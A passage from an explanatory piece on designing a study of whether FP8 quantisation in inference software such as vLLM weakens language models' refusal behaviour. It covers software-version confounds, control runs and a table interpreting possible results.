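Both precisions have to run on the same software and hardware, including parts that testers might not think to record. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 147* (2026) measured how much faster a model processed prompts after compilation, a step that turns its operations into optimised GPU code. With the GPU and model unchanged, switching to a different version of Triton, which generates this code, cut the speed gain from 62.8% to 0.8%. The experiment measured speed, not refusal, so it doesn't show that Triton affects safety, but it does show that a minor software update can substantially change a published result.

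The Hopper fault is more relevant to the question. Two long-context refusal studies of the same model could disagree just because one ran before the repair that Kübler and colleagues describe and the other ran after it. A useful report would give the versions of vLLM and Triton, the attention routine, the type and number of GPUs, and the scale factors.

vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which eliminated the label changes in Kadadekar's batching experiment, could remove one source of noise. Running both precisions in that mode would make an FP8 effect easier to detect. Most operators don't use it, however, so the study would also need runs in the standard mode. Repeating part of the study on a second GPU type and a later version of vLLM would show whether the verdict survives an ordinary upgrade.

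### What each result would mean

| Result | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Every model passes at 3 points, including on borderline prompts, and the positive control loses refusals | FP8 keeps the refusal rate within 3 points for these models and settings. Other families could still fail. |
| Every model passes, but all of them refuse nearly every prompt at both precisions | FP8 causes no large loss on blatant requests. It may still make jailbreaks easier. |
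| The positive control loses no refusals | The null results can't be trusted until the testers explain why. |
| The pooled result passes but one family fails | Operators can use FP8 with the families that passed. The other one needs a 16-bit cache or a tested repair. |
| The interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin | The study had too few prompts to decide. |
| The refusal rate is stable, but more individual refusals disappear than between two 16-bit runs | FP8 makes the model no more permissive overall, but operators can't rely on it to keep particular refusals. |
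| A 7B model fails and the 70B model from the same release passes | Larger models in that family are probably safer to run in FP8. Other families need their own comparison. |
| E4M3 fails with scale factors of 1.0 and passes with calibrated ones | Overflow is the likely cause, and operators should calibrate. |
| Short prompts pass and prompts of 128,000 tokens fail | Approval should stop at the longest context that passed. |
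| The real FP8 error removes refusals, but shuffled errors of the same size do not | The loss depends on which values are rounded and how, so a different format or a targeted repair might prevent it. |
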